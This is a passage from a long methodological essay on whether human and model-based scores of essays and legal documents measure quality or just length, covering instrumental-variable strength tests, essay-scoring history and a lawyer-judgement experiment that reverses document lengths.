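Suppose the reliable part of the residual predicts human ratings with a slope of 0.33. Noise in the residual shrinks the measured slope to 0.33 times the reliable share of the residual's variance. If the score's reliability is 0.95, the expected slope is 0.29 when score and length correlate at 0.80, but only 0.16 when they correlate at 0.95. With 400 documents, the standard errors are about 0.07 and 0.13. A study would almost certainly detect the signal at a correlation of 0.80, so a null result would be good evidence against a signal of that size. At 0.95, a null result would be very weak evidence because the study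 would detect the signal only about one time in four.

Once length is held fixed, the confidence interval for the remaining effect is more useful than whether that effect is significant. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) tested whether removing an internal feature linked to empathy from a language model made its answers less empathetic. A GPT-4o judge's ratings of cognitive empathy, or understanding what another person feels, fell by 0.40 points. With length and prompt held fixed, the drop was 0.13 and no longer significant. The paper concludes that length accounts for much of the original drop, and the smaller estimate suggests this. But the interval ran from a drop of 0.35 to a rise of 0.08, so nearly all of the original drop could remain after these controls.

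A separate classifier in that study provided a better check than the judge's adjusted ratings. It read only the first 64 tokens of each text, which limited any direct effect of length on its scores. The classifier's cognitive empathy score fell by 0.20, or by 0.19 (interval 0.03 to 0.35) after controlling for length.

### Giving the test more to work with

Repeating the scoring is the easiest improvement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* had each judge model score every response three times and used the average. Averaging three runs cuts the variance of the random noise to a third. In the difficult case, with both the reliability and the correlation with length at 0.95, the reliable share of the residual rises from 49% to 74%. This increase overstates the gain, because much of the variance left after removing length was noise, which averaging reduces. The chance of detecting the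 signal rises only from about one in four to one in three. If a model returns the same number every time, averaging repeated runs does not help, though averaging over differently worded prompts might.

Choosing the documents more carefully helps more. Scoring a document with a model costs less than having a person label it, so researchers can score a large pool before choosing which documents to label. They should include long documents with low scores and short ones with high scores. Suppose they score 3,000 documents and label the 400 whose scores lie farthest from the line that predicts score from length. If the residuals follow a bell curve, this selection roughly doubles their standard deviation among the labelled documents and raises the chance of detection in the difficult case to about 70%.

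Selecting documents by score and length doesn't bias the coefficient, provided the regression has the right shape, but selecting them by label would. However, because the sample is deliberately unusual, its plain correlation between score and label doesn't apply to ordinary documents. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how much the mix of examples can matter. Its judges compared pairs of answers to questions about images and tended to choose the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers resampled the pairs to raise that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

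Sometimes the pool contains too few documents of the required kind, as with the legal documents discussed later, where length and quality are very closely correlated. Researchers then have to change the texts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared the same models' responses under different verbosity conditions and fitted a line relating average score to average length in characters. This keeps differences between models out of the estimate, but it doesn't hold content fixed, because a model that writes more may also include more of the points that earn marks. Editing finished answers gives tighter control, provided annotators can agree that the meaning hasn't changed.

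### The first stage in instrumental-variable regression

Economists use "first stage" for a different regression, one that predicts the human label. Suppose researchers want to know whether better answers make people more likely to return to a chatbot. They could regress return visits on human ratings, but the ratings are noisy, and something unmeasured, such as the difficulty of the question, may affect both. Instrumental-variable regression adds another variable, the instrument, which is related to the ratings and is related to return visits only through them. If the model's score is the instrument, the first stage regresses the human ratings on score and length. The second stage regresses return visits on the predicted ratings and length.

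Because length appears in both stages, the method relies entirely on what the score adds beyond length. The F statistic measures how clearly the data show that contribution. With one instrument, it is the square of the first-stage coefficient divided by its standard error:

F = (0.333 / 0.0648)² ≈ 26

Leaving length out would give an F of 224, but that value is irrelevant if the second stage controls for length. When score and length correlate at 0.95, F falls to 5.8.

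The final estimate is the score's relation to return visits divided by its relation to human ratings, controlling for length in both. A low F means the denominator is small compared with its error, so the ratio can vary widely. Douglas Staiger and James Stock proposed an F of 10 as a rule of thumb in 1997. *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) explains that below this threshold, the estimates are biased and their confidence intervals are unreliable. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025), a review of a field that uses genetic variants as instruments, gives the same threshold.

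The invented data pass that test comfortably, but 10 is too lenient for a true 95% interval. In *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV*, Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2022) replace the single cut-off with a correction to the second-stage standard error that shrinks as F rises. They find that the usual standard error needs correcting unless F is at least about 104.7. It should be multiplied by about 1.23 when F is 26 and by about 2.7 when F is 5.8. When F is 3.84 or below, no finite interval is available. With the partial correlation of 0.25 from the invented data, reaching 104.7 would take nearly 1,600 documents.

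Lee and colleagues applied the correction to 61 papers from the *American Economic Review* that used a single instrument. About a quarter of the statistically significant results with an F above 10 lost their significance. The stricter threshold guards against the worst case, in which the errors in the two stages are very strongly correlated. In a 2020 draft, Lee and colleagues showed that the usual test is valid at any F if that correlation is no more than 0.565. Researchers rarely know the correlation, so the correction is the safer choice. The main alternative is the Anderson–Rubin test, which remains valid however weak the instrument is. *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models* (Li, 2025) compares the two approaches.

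A strong first stage shows that the score is relevant, meaning that it predicts the label given the controls, but not that the signal is genuine. The earlier example, in which verbosity accounts for the whole link between score and label, produces the same F of 26. If verbosity also affects whether people return, the score is related to return visits for a reason other than the ratings, and the final estimate is wrong. A larger sample would raise F but would not correct this error.

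In an extreme case, Espinal Maya used Sonnet's ratings of work tasks as an instrument for Haiku's in a regression on wages, and the first-stage F was 111,917. The instrument can correct for noise in Haiku's ratings if the two models' errors are independent. But if both models rate tasks with long descriptions too high, for example, that shared error makes F larger. On 114 tasks that a third model also rated, the two Claude models correlated at 0.77 with each other but at only 0.41 and 0.31 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. That seems wrong, since their closer agreement may come from shared errors, which the method assumes are absent. A model from another company would probably give a lower F, but its errors would be less likely to match Haiku's.

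## Test essays: does machine scoring add anything to a word count?

Automated essay marking began in 1966 with Project Essay Grade, a program developed at the University of Connecticut. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Ellis Page, who led the project, called a quality that matters in itself, such as apt word choice, a "trin". He called a stand-in that a computer could measure, such as the share of uncommon words, a "prox". Essay length, measured here in words, is also a prox.

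In the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by American high school students. The program measured 30 proxes in each essay, and a regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgements. The weighted proxes correlated with those judgements at 0.71. Essay length alone correlated at 0.32, less than average word length did (0.51), although the regression gave essay length the largest weight. Word count therefore explained about 10% of the variance in the teachers' judgements, and the full set of proxes explained about 50%, or 44% after a standard correction for fitting 30 predictors to 272 essays.

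The first essay-marking program predicted human marks much better than a word count alone, without understanding the essays. Page acknowledged that it largely ignored word order. In a further test, Page set the weights using 138 essays and applied them to 138 others. The program's marks correlated with those of four human judges about as well as the judges' marks correlated with one another.

Length remained the easiest prox to explain, because raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Education Week (1995) used it as an example when reporting on a trial of Page's program with 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing exam. Page told the newspaper that "the proxes do a good job". *Computer Analysis of the TOEFL Test of Written English (TWE)* (1998) found that word count and average word length together predicted essay scores quite well on the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL),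 which many universities require of applicants who are not native speakers.

### E-rater against the word count

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL, began scoring essays with its own program, e-rater, in 1999. Its developers left out direct measures of length because length was not in the human raters' scoring guide. Length still affects the scores, though, because a longer essay has room for more of almost anything a program counts, including clauses and linking phrases.

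*Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) examined how much e-rater added to length in predicting human ratings of TOEFL essays. The baseline used only the number of words and its square, so the benefit of extra words could shrink as essays got longer. It explained 53% of the variance in human ratings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.73, which is higher than Page reached with 30 proxes. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites the 53% figure as evidence that length and ratings are strongly related.

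The early version, e-rater99, explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what length predicted. A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better and depended less on length. Chodorow and Burstein attribute this to its greater reliance on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. Both versions might have looked good on correlation alone, but testing for added variance showed the difference between them.

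They also compared test-takers whose native languages were Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. Human and e-rater01 scores showed the same pattern of differences between these groups, even with length controlled. This is evidence that the groups' scores didn't differ only because some groups wrote more. But e-rater could still have picked up some other preference from the raters, since developers fitted its early versions to human scores.

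Vocabulary, like length, is a proxy for writing quality. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman objects that the next version of e-rater rewarded long and rare words, and so scored "egregious" above "bad". A program that rewards such words may predict raters' marks better than length does and still encourage bad writing.

### Why agreement with raters is a weak test

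By the early 2000s, developers usually validated an essay scorer by showing that it agreed with a human rater about as often as two human raters agreed with each other. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) rejected this test as insufficient, even though they worked for ETS and their own program passed it. They argued that a scorer using only essay length could agree with raters almost as well as raters agreed with each other, and "clearly, such a system is not valid".

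A scorer can agree with a rater better than a second rater does, although Attali and Burstein argued that this was impossible and that trying to beat the human agreement rate was therefore pointless. If two raters correlate at 0.64 because each adds independent random error to the same underlying judgement, a scorer that captured the judgement without error would correlate with either rater at 0.80, the square root of 0.64. In Attali and Burstein's data, e-rater agreed with the second rater at least as well as the first rater did in every testing programme but one. A scorer therefore has more room to improve on a word count than their argument allows, though it could do so by copying the raters' shared biases.

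Their new version of e-rater used ten features, which they had tried to make relatively independent of length. For errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, the program divided the number of errors by the number of words. Many essays had no errors of a given type, so it first added one to each count, and then took the logarithm of the result:

error feature = log[(errors + 1) / words]

Because one is added to the error count, the feature still favours longer essays among those with few errors. An error-free essay of 100 words gets the same value as a 400-word essay with three errors, and an error-free essay of 400 words gets a better value than both.

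Two other features had the largest weights. "Organization" compared the parts of an essay, such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, with those expected in a five-paragraph essay. "Development" was the average length of the parts in words. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives roughly the length of the essay, so the two features together can measure length even if neither does alone. Perelman reports that Attali and another ETS researcher later found both features so closely related to word count that word count could replace them.

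In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, Attali (2007) then tried giving the features equal weights. The resulting score was just as reliable and had a significantly lower correlation with length. It still reproduced the differences in human scores between countries and between essay topics. This suggests that some of e-rater's dependence on length came from choosing weights to match human raters, and that ETS could reduce it with little loss of reliability.

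### Scores on two different topics

Attali and Burstein proposed comparing a student's scores on essays about different topics, rather than measuring agreement on a single essay. If a score reflects a student's writing ability, it should be similar on both essays. They found almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12 who had each submitted two. E-rater's scores on the two essays correlated at 0.59, and the average of two human raters' scores correlated at 0.58, so a single E-rater score was about as consistent as the average of two human scores.

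They then correlated e-rater's score on one essay with the human score on the other. They divided the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, to estimate what it would be if both scores were perfectly consistent. The result was 0.97, and they concluded that e-rater measures virtually the same thing as human raters.

This is a better test than single-essay agreement, because chance features of a single essay can't produce the match. But some students consistently write more than others. In Page's data, the lengths of two essays by the same student about a month apart correlated at 0.55, nearly as high as e-rater's 0.59. A word count might therefore do well on the cross-topic test too, and the 0.97 would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for word count.

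The corrected correlation can also be high when two tests measure different skills, because students who are good at one part of English tend to be good at others. Attali and Burstein cite a 1979 study of 234 students in which a multiple-choice test of written English, which required no essay writing, had a corrected correlation of 0.90 with performance on writing tasks.

### Is length part of good writing?

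All of these comparisons use human ratings as the standard, and the raters favour long essays. When the SAT, the American college admissions test, introduced a 25-minute essay in 2005, critics complained that it rewarded wordiness. Perelman told a reporter that a grade based on length alone would be right over 90% of the time.

Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, checked this for the College Board, which runs the SAT, using 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. The essays averaged 290 words. Word count correlated with the score at 0.62 and explained 39% of the variance. On the scale of 2 to 12, each extra 100 words went with about 1.3 more points, and the typical error in predicting a score from length was 1.4 points. The relation is strong, but length is nowhere near accurate enough as a predictor to replace reading the essays. Perelman's figure came from a small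 set of essays used to train raters, which were probably clearer examples of each grade than ordinary essays.

Kobrin and her co-authors defend the remaining relation between length and score. They argue that students need a certain length to develop a point of view, and that raters are supposed to reward development. They also note that one essay of 220 words received 11 points and one of 329 words received the full 12. These essays show that a high score doesn't require a very long answer, but few critics had claimed that it did.

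One of their results is harder to defend. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 points, and those that didn't averaged 5.3. After controlling for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5. When essays have the same number of words, the ones that reach the second page mostly do so because of larger handwriting or wider spacing, so raters may have responded to how long an essay looked. The evidence is only suggestive, because the analysis assumed that word count has a linear effect on scores. If the real effect is curved, the remaining difference could reflect that curve instead.

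Studies that score several aspects of writing separately can help to distinguish skill from bias. If long essays simply impress raters, length should raise all the scores, including those for spelling and grammar. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study of primary school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with both the overall rating and the content rating, but at only 0.09 with the rating for language mechanics. This fits the view that raters reward longer texts for saying more. Evidence from the TOEFL supports this view less. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008) had people rate essays on six aspects and found that the high correlations among these ratings and the overall score were largely due to length.

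Length also accounts for less of the variance in scores when students have more time. In results Perelman compiled from College Board reports, other studies and assessments at MIT, it accounted for about 40% to 60% of the variance with a limit of 25 minutes, about 20% with an hour, and 10% or less with 72 hours. In a study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, the figure was 1.7%. Perelman concludes that length matters mainly because students are given an artificial task, writing quickly about something they may never have considered.

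These results come from different students and tests, and part of the fall could reflect word limits, which leave length little room to vary. Still, the pattern is harder to explain if length is simply part of good writing than if length in a short test shows how fluently a student can write under pressure. Whether fluency should count towards the score depends on what the test is for. There is a decent case for counting it in a foreign-language exam, where students who struggle for words write less.

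### Length beyond language proficiency

Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with a regression and an experiment. The regression used 2,389 essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to answer a TOEFL question on whether it is more important for teachers to relate well to students than to know their subject. The essays averaged 311 words, and trained ETS raters scored them from 0 to 5.

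The researchers reasoned that if length is a sign of competence, it should be closely related to students' English proficiency and add little once proficiency is controlled for. They measured proficiency through the students' English grades, reading and listening tests, and confidence in their own writing, and combined these into one unobserved variable, as Westfall and Yarkoni recommend for noisy controls.

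Proficiency and essay length correlated at 0.36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and country explained 38% of the variance in essay scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. Fleckenstein and colleagues say this could support the view that raters are biased towards length.

The result supports that view only if the proficiency measure covers what the essay is supposed to test. None of the measure's four parts tests writing directly. A student may read and listen well but struggle to build an argument in half an hour, and if such students write less, length will predict the scores because it reflects writing skill. The 24 points combine writing skill that the proficiency measure missed with credit that raters gave to length itself. The researchers acknowledge that their measure was incomplete and suggest adding grammar, vocabulary and writing in the students' first language.

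### The trainee teachers

For the experiment, Fleckenstein and colleagues chose 45 of the essays so that length and quality were unrelated. They measured quality by the ETS scores and used only essays on which both raters had agreed. They picked five essays for each combination of three scores (2, 3 and 4) and three lengths (up to 261 words, 262 to 318, and 319 or more). Of the 1,308 eligible essays, only 15 were long with a score of 2, and only 22 were short with a score of 4.

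The raters were 84 trainee teachers at a German university with no experience of marking such essays. Each marked nine of them, one from each combination, using the ETS scoring guide. The researchers expected longer essays to receive higher marks, but the trainees gave them lower ones:

| ETS score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
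| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| Average | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The penalty was largest for weak essays. Trainees may have thought that writing in a foreign language was mainly about avoiding mistakes, and a long, weak essay contains more of them. They may also have underestimated how hard it is to write much in 30 minutes, since the German school exams they knew usually allowed closer to 90.

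It is tempting to conclude that the trainees were biased against length. But the experiment held the professionals' scores constant, and those may themselves reward length. Suppose that

professional score = quality + b × length

trainee score = quality + c × length

where b and c are the credit each group gives to length. Replacing quality in the second line with the professional score minus b × length gives

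trainee score = professional score + (c − b) × length

Among essays with the same professional score, the experiment can therefore reveal only the difference between c and b. A negative difference could mean that the professionals judged fairly and the trainees penalised length, or equally that the trainees judged fairly and the professionals rewarded length. In the second case, a long essay with a score of 3 is worse than a short essay with the same score, because the long one earned some of its marks through length. The experiment supports only the conclusion that the trainees gave length less credit than the professionals did.

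Random errors in the professional scores are unlikely to explain the result. Long essays usually scored well, so a long essay with a score of 2 was more likely than a short one to have been marked too low. That would have raised the trainees' marks for long essays.

Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained raters, so they treat the professionals' habit of rewarding length as partly a sensible rule of thumb. That argument isn't very convincing, because training can teach a bias as well as remove one. They themselves cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores correlated slightly more strongly with length than novices' scores did. A better test would keep an essay's argument and examples fixed and change only its length, as Kobrin and her co-authors proposed for the SAT.

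### Language models as essay markers

Earlier scoring programs measured chosen features and mostly learned their weights from human marks. A language model can mark an essay from written instructions, without training on marked examples, so it doesn't have to reproduce a particular group of raters' preference for length. In recent studies, its marks have often followed length less closely than human marks do.

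*How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tested models small enough to run on a home computer. It measured their agreement with human marks using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements most. As a baseline, the study converted length directly into marks, giving the longest essay on a topic the top mark and the shortest the bottom one. This reached a kappa of 0.523, higher than any model's. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, for example, reached 0.353.

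In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and method, the models increasingly underrated essays, relative to human marks, as length increased. The study calls this the opposite of the preference for verbosity that other researchers have found in judge models. But human marks rise steeply with length on these essays, so a model whose marks rise less steeply will appear to underrate long essays even if it also favours length.

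Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested larger open models on three collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 contains persuasive essays by American school students, each with one overall mark. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English, marked separately on six traits in ELLIPSE and three in DREsS. Llama-3.1-70B was the best marker. On ASAP 2.0, essay length correlated at 0.71 with the human marks but only 0.47 with the model's.

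They did not control for length, but their published results allow a rough calculation. Kappa depends on the correlation between two markers, the difference between their average marks and how widely each spreads them. Knowing the others, one can work back to the correlation, and from there to the variance explained. The last three columns are reconstructed in this way for the shorter of the study's two prompts, averaging over traits:

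| Essays | Length and human marks | Length and model marks | Human and model marks | Variance explained by length | By length and model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 50% | 61% |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 26% |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3% | 26% |

On ASAP 2.0, the model alone explains 38% of the variance in human marks, which is less than word count does, but adding it to word count raises the variance explained by about 11 percentage points. A model that predicts marks less well than word count, as the small models did, may therefore still add information. On ELLIPSE, length explains almost none of the variance in human marks, and nearly all of the model's agreement with them comes from something else. Five of the six ELLIPSE traits concern language, such as grammar and vocabulary, so the weak relation with length resembles the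 one for language mechanics in primary school writing.

Kucia and colleagues interpret the model's lower correlation with length on ASAP 2.0 as a sign that it follows the marking criteria and avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality. That may be so, but more random errors in any marker's scores would also lower their correlation with length. A model that simply reproduced the human marks with random errors added would have a correlation with length of about 0.44 if the human marks were perfectly reliable, and 0.55 if their reliability was 0.80. The model's actual correlation, 0.47, is between these values.

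On the other two collections, the model seems to give length more weight than the raters did. By the same calculation, with a human reliability of 0.80, a noisy copy of the human marks would correlate with length at about 0.22 on DREsS and 0.11 on ELLIPSE. The model's marks correlated at 0.39 and 0.33. Whether the model gives length more or less weight than people do therefore depends on the essays and the marking scheme.

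These models are well behind the strongest current systems, and Kucia and colleagues deliberately left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Better models may add more to a word count, but the studies don't show how much.

Schools already use language models to mark writing. No More Marking, a British company that sells such a service, says in *AI assessments for KS3 English Literature* that some very early AI marking models were extremely consistent from run to run because they were largely judging surface features like length. *The black box of AI assessment*, by two of the company's leaders, Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that its current models agree with human judges on which of two pieces is better 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 85% between two humans. It also reports that the models' scores for the same children are consistent from one session to the next, and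 that scores rise with age as expected, quickly at first and then more slowly.

This is encouraging, but word count could plausibly do well on all three tests. Longer essays tend to get better marks, children who write a lot in one session tend to do so in the next, and older children write more. Christodoulou and Wheadon mention a model that measures only length as an extreme case of a reliable but meaningless marker. Running the same three comparisons on word count would show how much of their models' success could be matched by a program that only counts words.

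## Legal documents: what happened when the weaker answer was made the longer one

Fleckenstein and colleagues had only 15 long, low-scoring essays to choose from, which was enough for an experiment, but sometimes even a large data set has almost no such cases. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to choose between legal documents of different intended quality, and the better document was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. When the researchers made the weaker documents longer than the better ones, the lawyers no longer preferred the better ones.

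### Thirty tasks at three levels of quality

The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey. They included revising an indemnification clause to favour the client and outlining the best objection to a subpoena. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 documents at each of three intended levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompts differed only in a profile that set six qualities to the chosen level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance.

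The profile didn't mention length (measured here in words), and every prompt included an instruction to be concise. But completeness meant covering all the relevant points and depth meant examining their implications, which both take more words. So the extra length came at least partly from asking for better work.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. They made 1,530 choices between pairs of documents, with no ties allowed, and picked the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time (95% interval 62.2% to 71.5%). The intended quality is used here in place of the model's score used elsewhere, and the lawyers' choices are the human labels.

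On other tasks, the same lawyers scored documents one at a time against a rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points. These scores put two documents in the intended order only 54.2% of the time. The gap looks much wider when the judgements on each task are pooled, with an average rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for the paired choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes the paired judgements as recovering the order "almost perfectly".

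Pooling the lawyers' choices makes a modest preference look like near-perfect judgement. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 choices. If each choice has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 90% of the time. Pooling would have the same effect if the lawyers had a modest preference for longer documents. A program that always picked the longer document would match the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did.

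This also makes it hard to rank judge models from the data. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the document with the higher intended quality 89.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 59.9%. Opus may be much better at recognising good legal work, or it may just pick longer documents more often.

Yang and colleagues checked that the levels differed in quality. A legal expert reviewed the documents, and GPT-5.4 chose excellent documents over good ones in 69 of 100 pairs and good over intermediate ones in 67 of 100. GPT-5.4 was instructed not to reward verbosity by itself. But the better documents were presumably longer too, so the check has the same weakness as the main experiment.

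### Why regression can't separate quality from length here

A regression separates two influences using cases where they predict different outcomes. Here, the stronger document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the 1,530 comparisons, which leaves only about 11 where the weaker document was longer.

Suppose a lawyer's choice depends on which document is better and which is longer. In about 1,519 comparisons, the better document is also the longer one, so the choices show only the sum of the two effects, which is about 17 percentage points above an even split. The other 11 comparisons show the difference between the effects, but a percentage based on 11 choices has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Combining the two groups gives separate estimates for quality and length, each with a margin of about 15 points, which is nearly as large as the 17-point sum.

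In a first-stage variance check, knowing which document is longer would explain about 97% of the variance in which is better. Reducing the margins from 15 points to 5 would take about 14,000 comparisons. Even then, the estimates would depend on about 100 exceptions, in which an excellent document was unusually short or a weaker one unusually long, perhaps for reasons that also affected its quality.

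Adding more text features doesn't help. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the lawyers' choices from word count, sentence length, readability and the numbers of headings and list items. They got an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. But in these data, always predicting the longer document would give about 0.67, and so would always predicting the better one. The result therefore doesn't show whether the lawyers were choosing by length or by quality.

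Regression can be more informative when the compared answers overlap in length. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contracts professors compared short answers by their colleagues with answers by two AI systems. The researchers told the systems to keep to the usual length of the professors' answers, ideally about 90 words. The professors preferred the AI answers 75% of the time. Longer answers still won more often, but the AI answers did better than a regression on length and six other text features predicted. The researchers conclude that content probably explains part of the advantage, and warn against reading the estimates for individual features as causal.

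Length is also a manageable problem in *GitSearch* (2026), which tested a system that writes notes adding context to social media posts. Its notes averaged 225 characters, compared with 188 for human ones. In a regression on 400 helpfulness ratings, the system's notes still scored 0.52 points higher after controlling for length. The paper attributes this to the quality of the content, which goes a little too far because a difference in tone could also explain the advantage. But *GitSearch* had notes of similar length to compare, while the legal data contain almost no answers of similar length.

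### Large and small differences in length

Yang and colleagues could still test whether lawyers chose the better document more often when it was longer by a wider margin. They divided the comparisons into quarters by length gap. The better document's win rate ranged from 64.0% to 70.7% across the quarters, with no clear trend.

This is some evidence against a preference that grows steadily with length. However, each quarter contains only about 380 choices, so the difference between any two quarters has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, even if we treat every choice as independent. A margin that large could easily hide a moderate trend.

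The trend would also be flat if lawyers favoured whichever document looked more thorough, largely regardless of how much longer it was. The better document was longer in almost every comparison in all four quarters, so that preference would raise all four win rates equally. Testing for it requires pairs of equal length, or pairs in which the weaker document is longer, and the quarters contain almost none.

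The length gap is also related to quality, since excellent and intermediate documents probably differ more in both length and substance than excellent and good ones do. If so, the win rate should rise with the gap whether or not length influences lawyers, which makes the flat trend a little puzzling.

### Reversing the lengths

To get the missing comparisons, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent documents and regenerated the weaker ones to be longer. Lawyers from the original study judged 300 new pairs, each matched to an original comparison. The excellent documents won 70.3% of the original comparisons and 43.7% of the new ones.

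The fall of 26.7 points (before rounding) is large. The win rate should have stayed near 70% if the lawyers were responding only to a quality difference that regeneration left unchanged, and fallen to about 30% if they were responding only to which document was longer. The actual win rate was between these two figures, but closer to 30%.

Yang and colleagues divided the original advantage into a part associated with length and a remainder. Call these parts A and B, measured in percentage points above an even split. In the original pairs, both favour the excellent document:

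50 + B + A = 70.3

In the reversed pairs, the length part favours the other document:

50 + B − A = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes B:

2A = 26.7, so A = 13.3

Adding them removes A:

100 + 2B = 114.0, so B = 7.0

Of the excellent document's original 20.3-point advantage, 13.3 points are therefore associated with length and 7.0 remain. This split assumes that length helps the longer document equally in both sets of pairs.

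Treating all the judgements as independent gives rough 95% intervals of 9.5 to 17.2 points for length and 3.2 to 10.8 for the remainder. These are probably too narrow, since each lawyer judged several pairs. The published interval around 66.9% allows for this and is about twice as wide as independence would imply. Doubling the margins here gives 5.7 to 21.0 for length and −0.6 to 14.6 for the remainder. There is therefore strong evidence that something associated with length mattered, but weaker evidence that anything else did.

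Win rates can't go above 100%, so adding and subtracting percentage points is only an approximation. A calculation with log-odds, which accounts for that limit, gives nearly the same result, with 13.6 points for length acting alone and 7.5 for the remainder.

### What else the reversal may have changed

The assumption that reversal changes only the sign of the length part is important, but it may not hold, because some of the text the model added to make a document longer may have been useful legal analysis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that regenerating documents and selecting them to meet a word-count target may have changed their quality in other ways. They say the design does not separate a bias towards length from a response to substance.

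The equations show how much this could matter. Suppose regeneration changed the quality of the weaker document by an amount worth D points of win rate. The second equation becomes 50 + B − D − A = 43.7, and there are now three unknowns but still only two equations. Each assumed value of D gives a different answer:

| Effect of regeneration on the weaker document's quality | Part due to length | Original advantage in quality |
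| --- | --- | --- |
| Loses 14.0 points | 20.3 | 0.0 |
| No change | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| Gains 10.0 points | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| Gains 26.7 points | 0.0 | 20.3 |

Length itself could explain all of the lawyers' original preference if the longer versions were mostly padding and read worse, or none of it if they contained enough new analysis. In the second case, the supposedly weaker documents must have become better than the excellent ones, because they won more than half of the reversed comparisons. That seems unlikely on average but is possible, since having more words to fill may have led the model to cover more points.

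Extra length may also help some documents more than others. The trainee teachers in the essay experiment penalised length most in weak essays. If extra length helped the weaker legal documents only half as much as the excellent ones, it would account for 17.8 points of the original advantage, leaving 2.6. The figures would be the same if length helped both equally but the reversed gaps had only half the effect of the original ones.

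The rubric scores partly indicate what the extra words in the original documents contained. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, usually completeness. If the longer documents covered more of what a lawyer needs, they should have met more of the criteria. But when Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate documents on each criterion that awarded points, the excellent one scored higher in only 14.1% of comparisons, lower in 10.5%, and the same in the rest.

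This makes it less likely that the extra length consisted mainly of required points, but it doesn't rule out better analysis of the points both documents covered. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers recognise depth and persuasive force without being able to list them in advance. If so, the rubric scores would miss much of the difference.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores suggest that longer documents also contained more mistakes. Average points awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate documents to 10.3 for excellent ones, but average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the excellent documents scored slightly lower overall.

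### What a cleaner experiment would need

A better design would give each task a short and a long document at both levels of quality. Lawyers could then compare documents of different quality at equal length, and documents of equal quality at different lengths. Lengthening the excellent documents by the same procedure as the weaker ones would show how much the procedure changes the lawyers' choices. Shortening both would also help, because cutting repetition is less likely than adding text to introduce new analysis.

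Other lawyers would have to check the substance of each version without knowing its intended level. They could list the distinct legal points and errors in the short and long versions, and reject any pair in which those lists differed. This may be hard, as Chen and colleagues found with their lengthening edits. If the lawyers judged the original and altered pairs in random order in the same sessions, changes in their standards would not affect the result.

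Some of the necessary documents may already exist. The 4,500 generated documents form 225,000 pairs that share a task but differ in level. If the weaker document is longer in 0.7% of these, as in the pairs the lawyers saw, there are about 1,600 such pairs, and probably more in which the two documents are nearly equal in length. These pairs would be concentrated in certain tasks and would include some odd documents.

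Quality can also vary without much change in length, especially in law, where a single mistake can ruin a document. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which a judge model gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. Human examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Researchers could plant or correct such an error in a few words and see whether lawyers or judge models detected the change. This would test only one aspect of quality, but length would be unlikely to explain the result.

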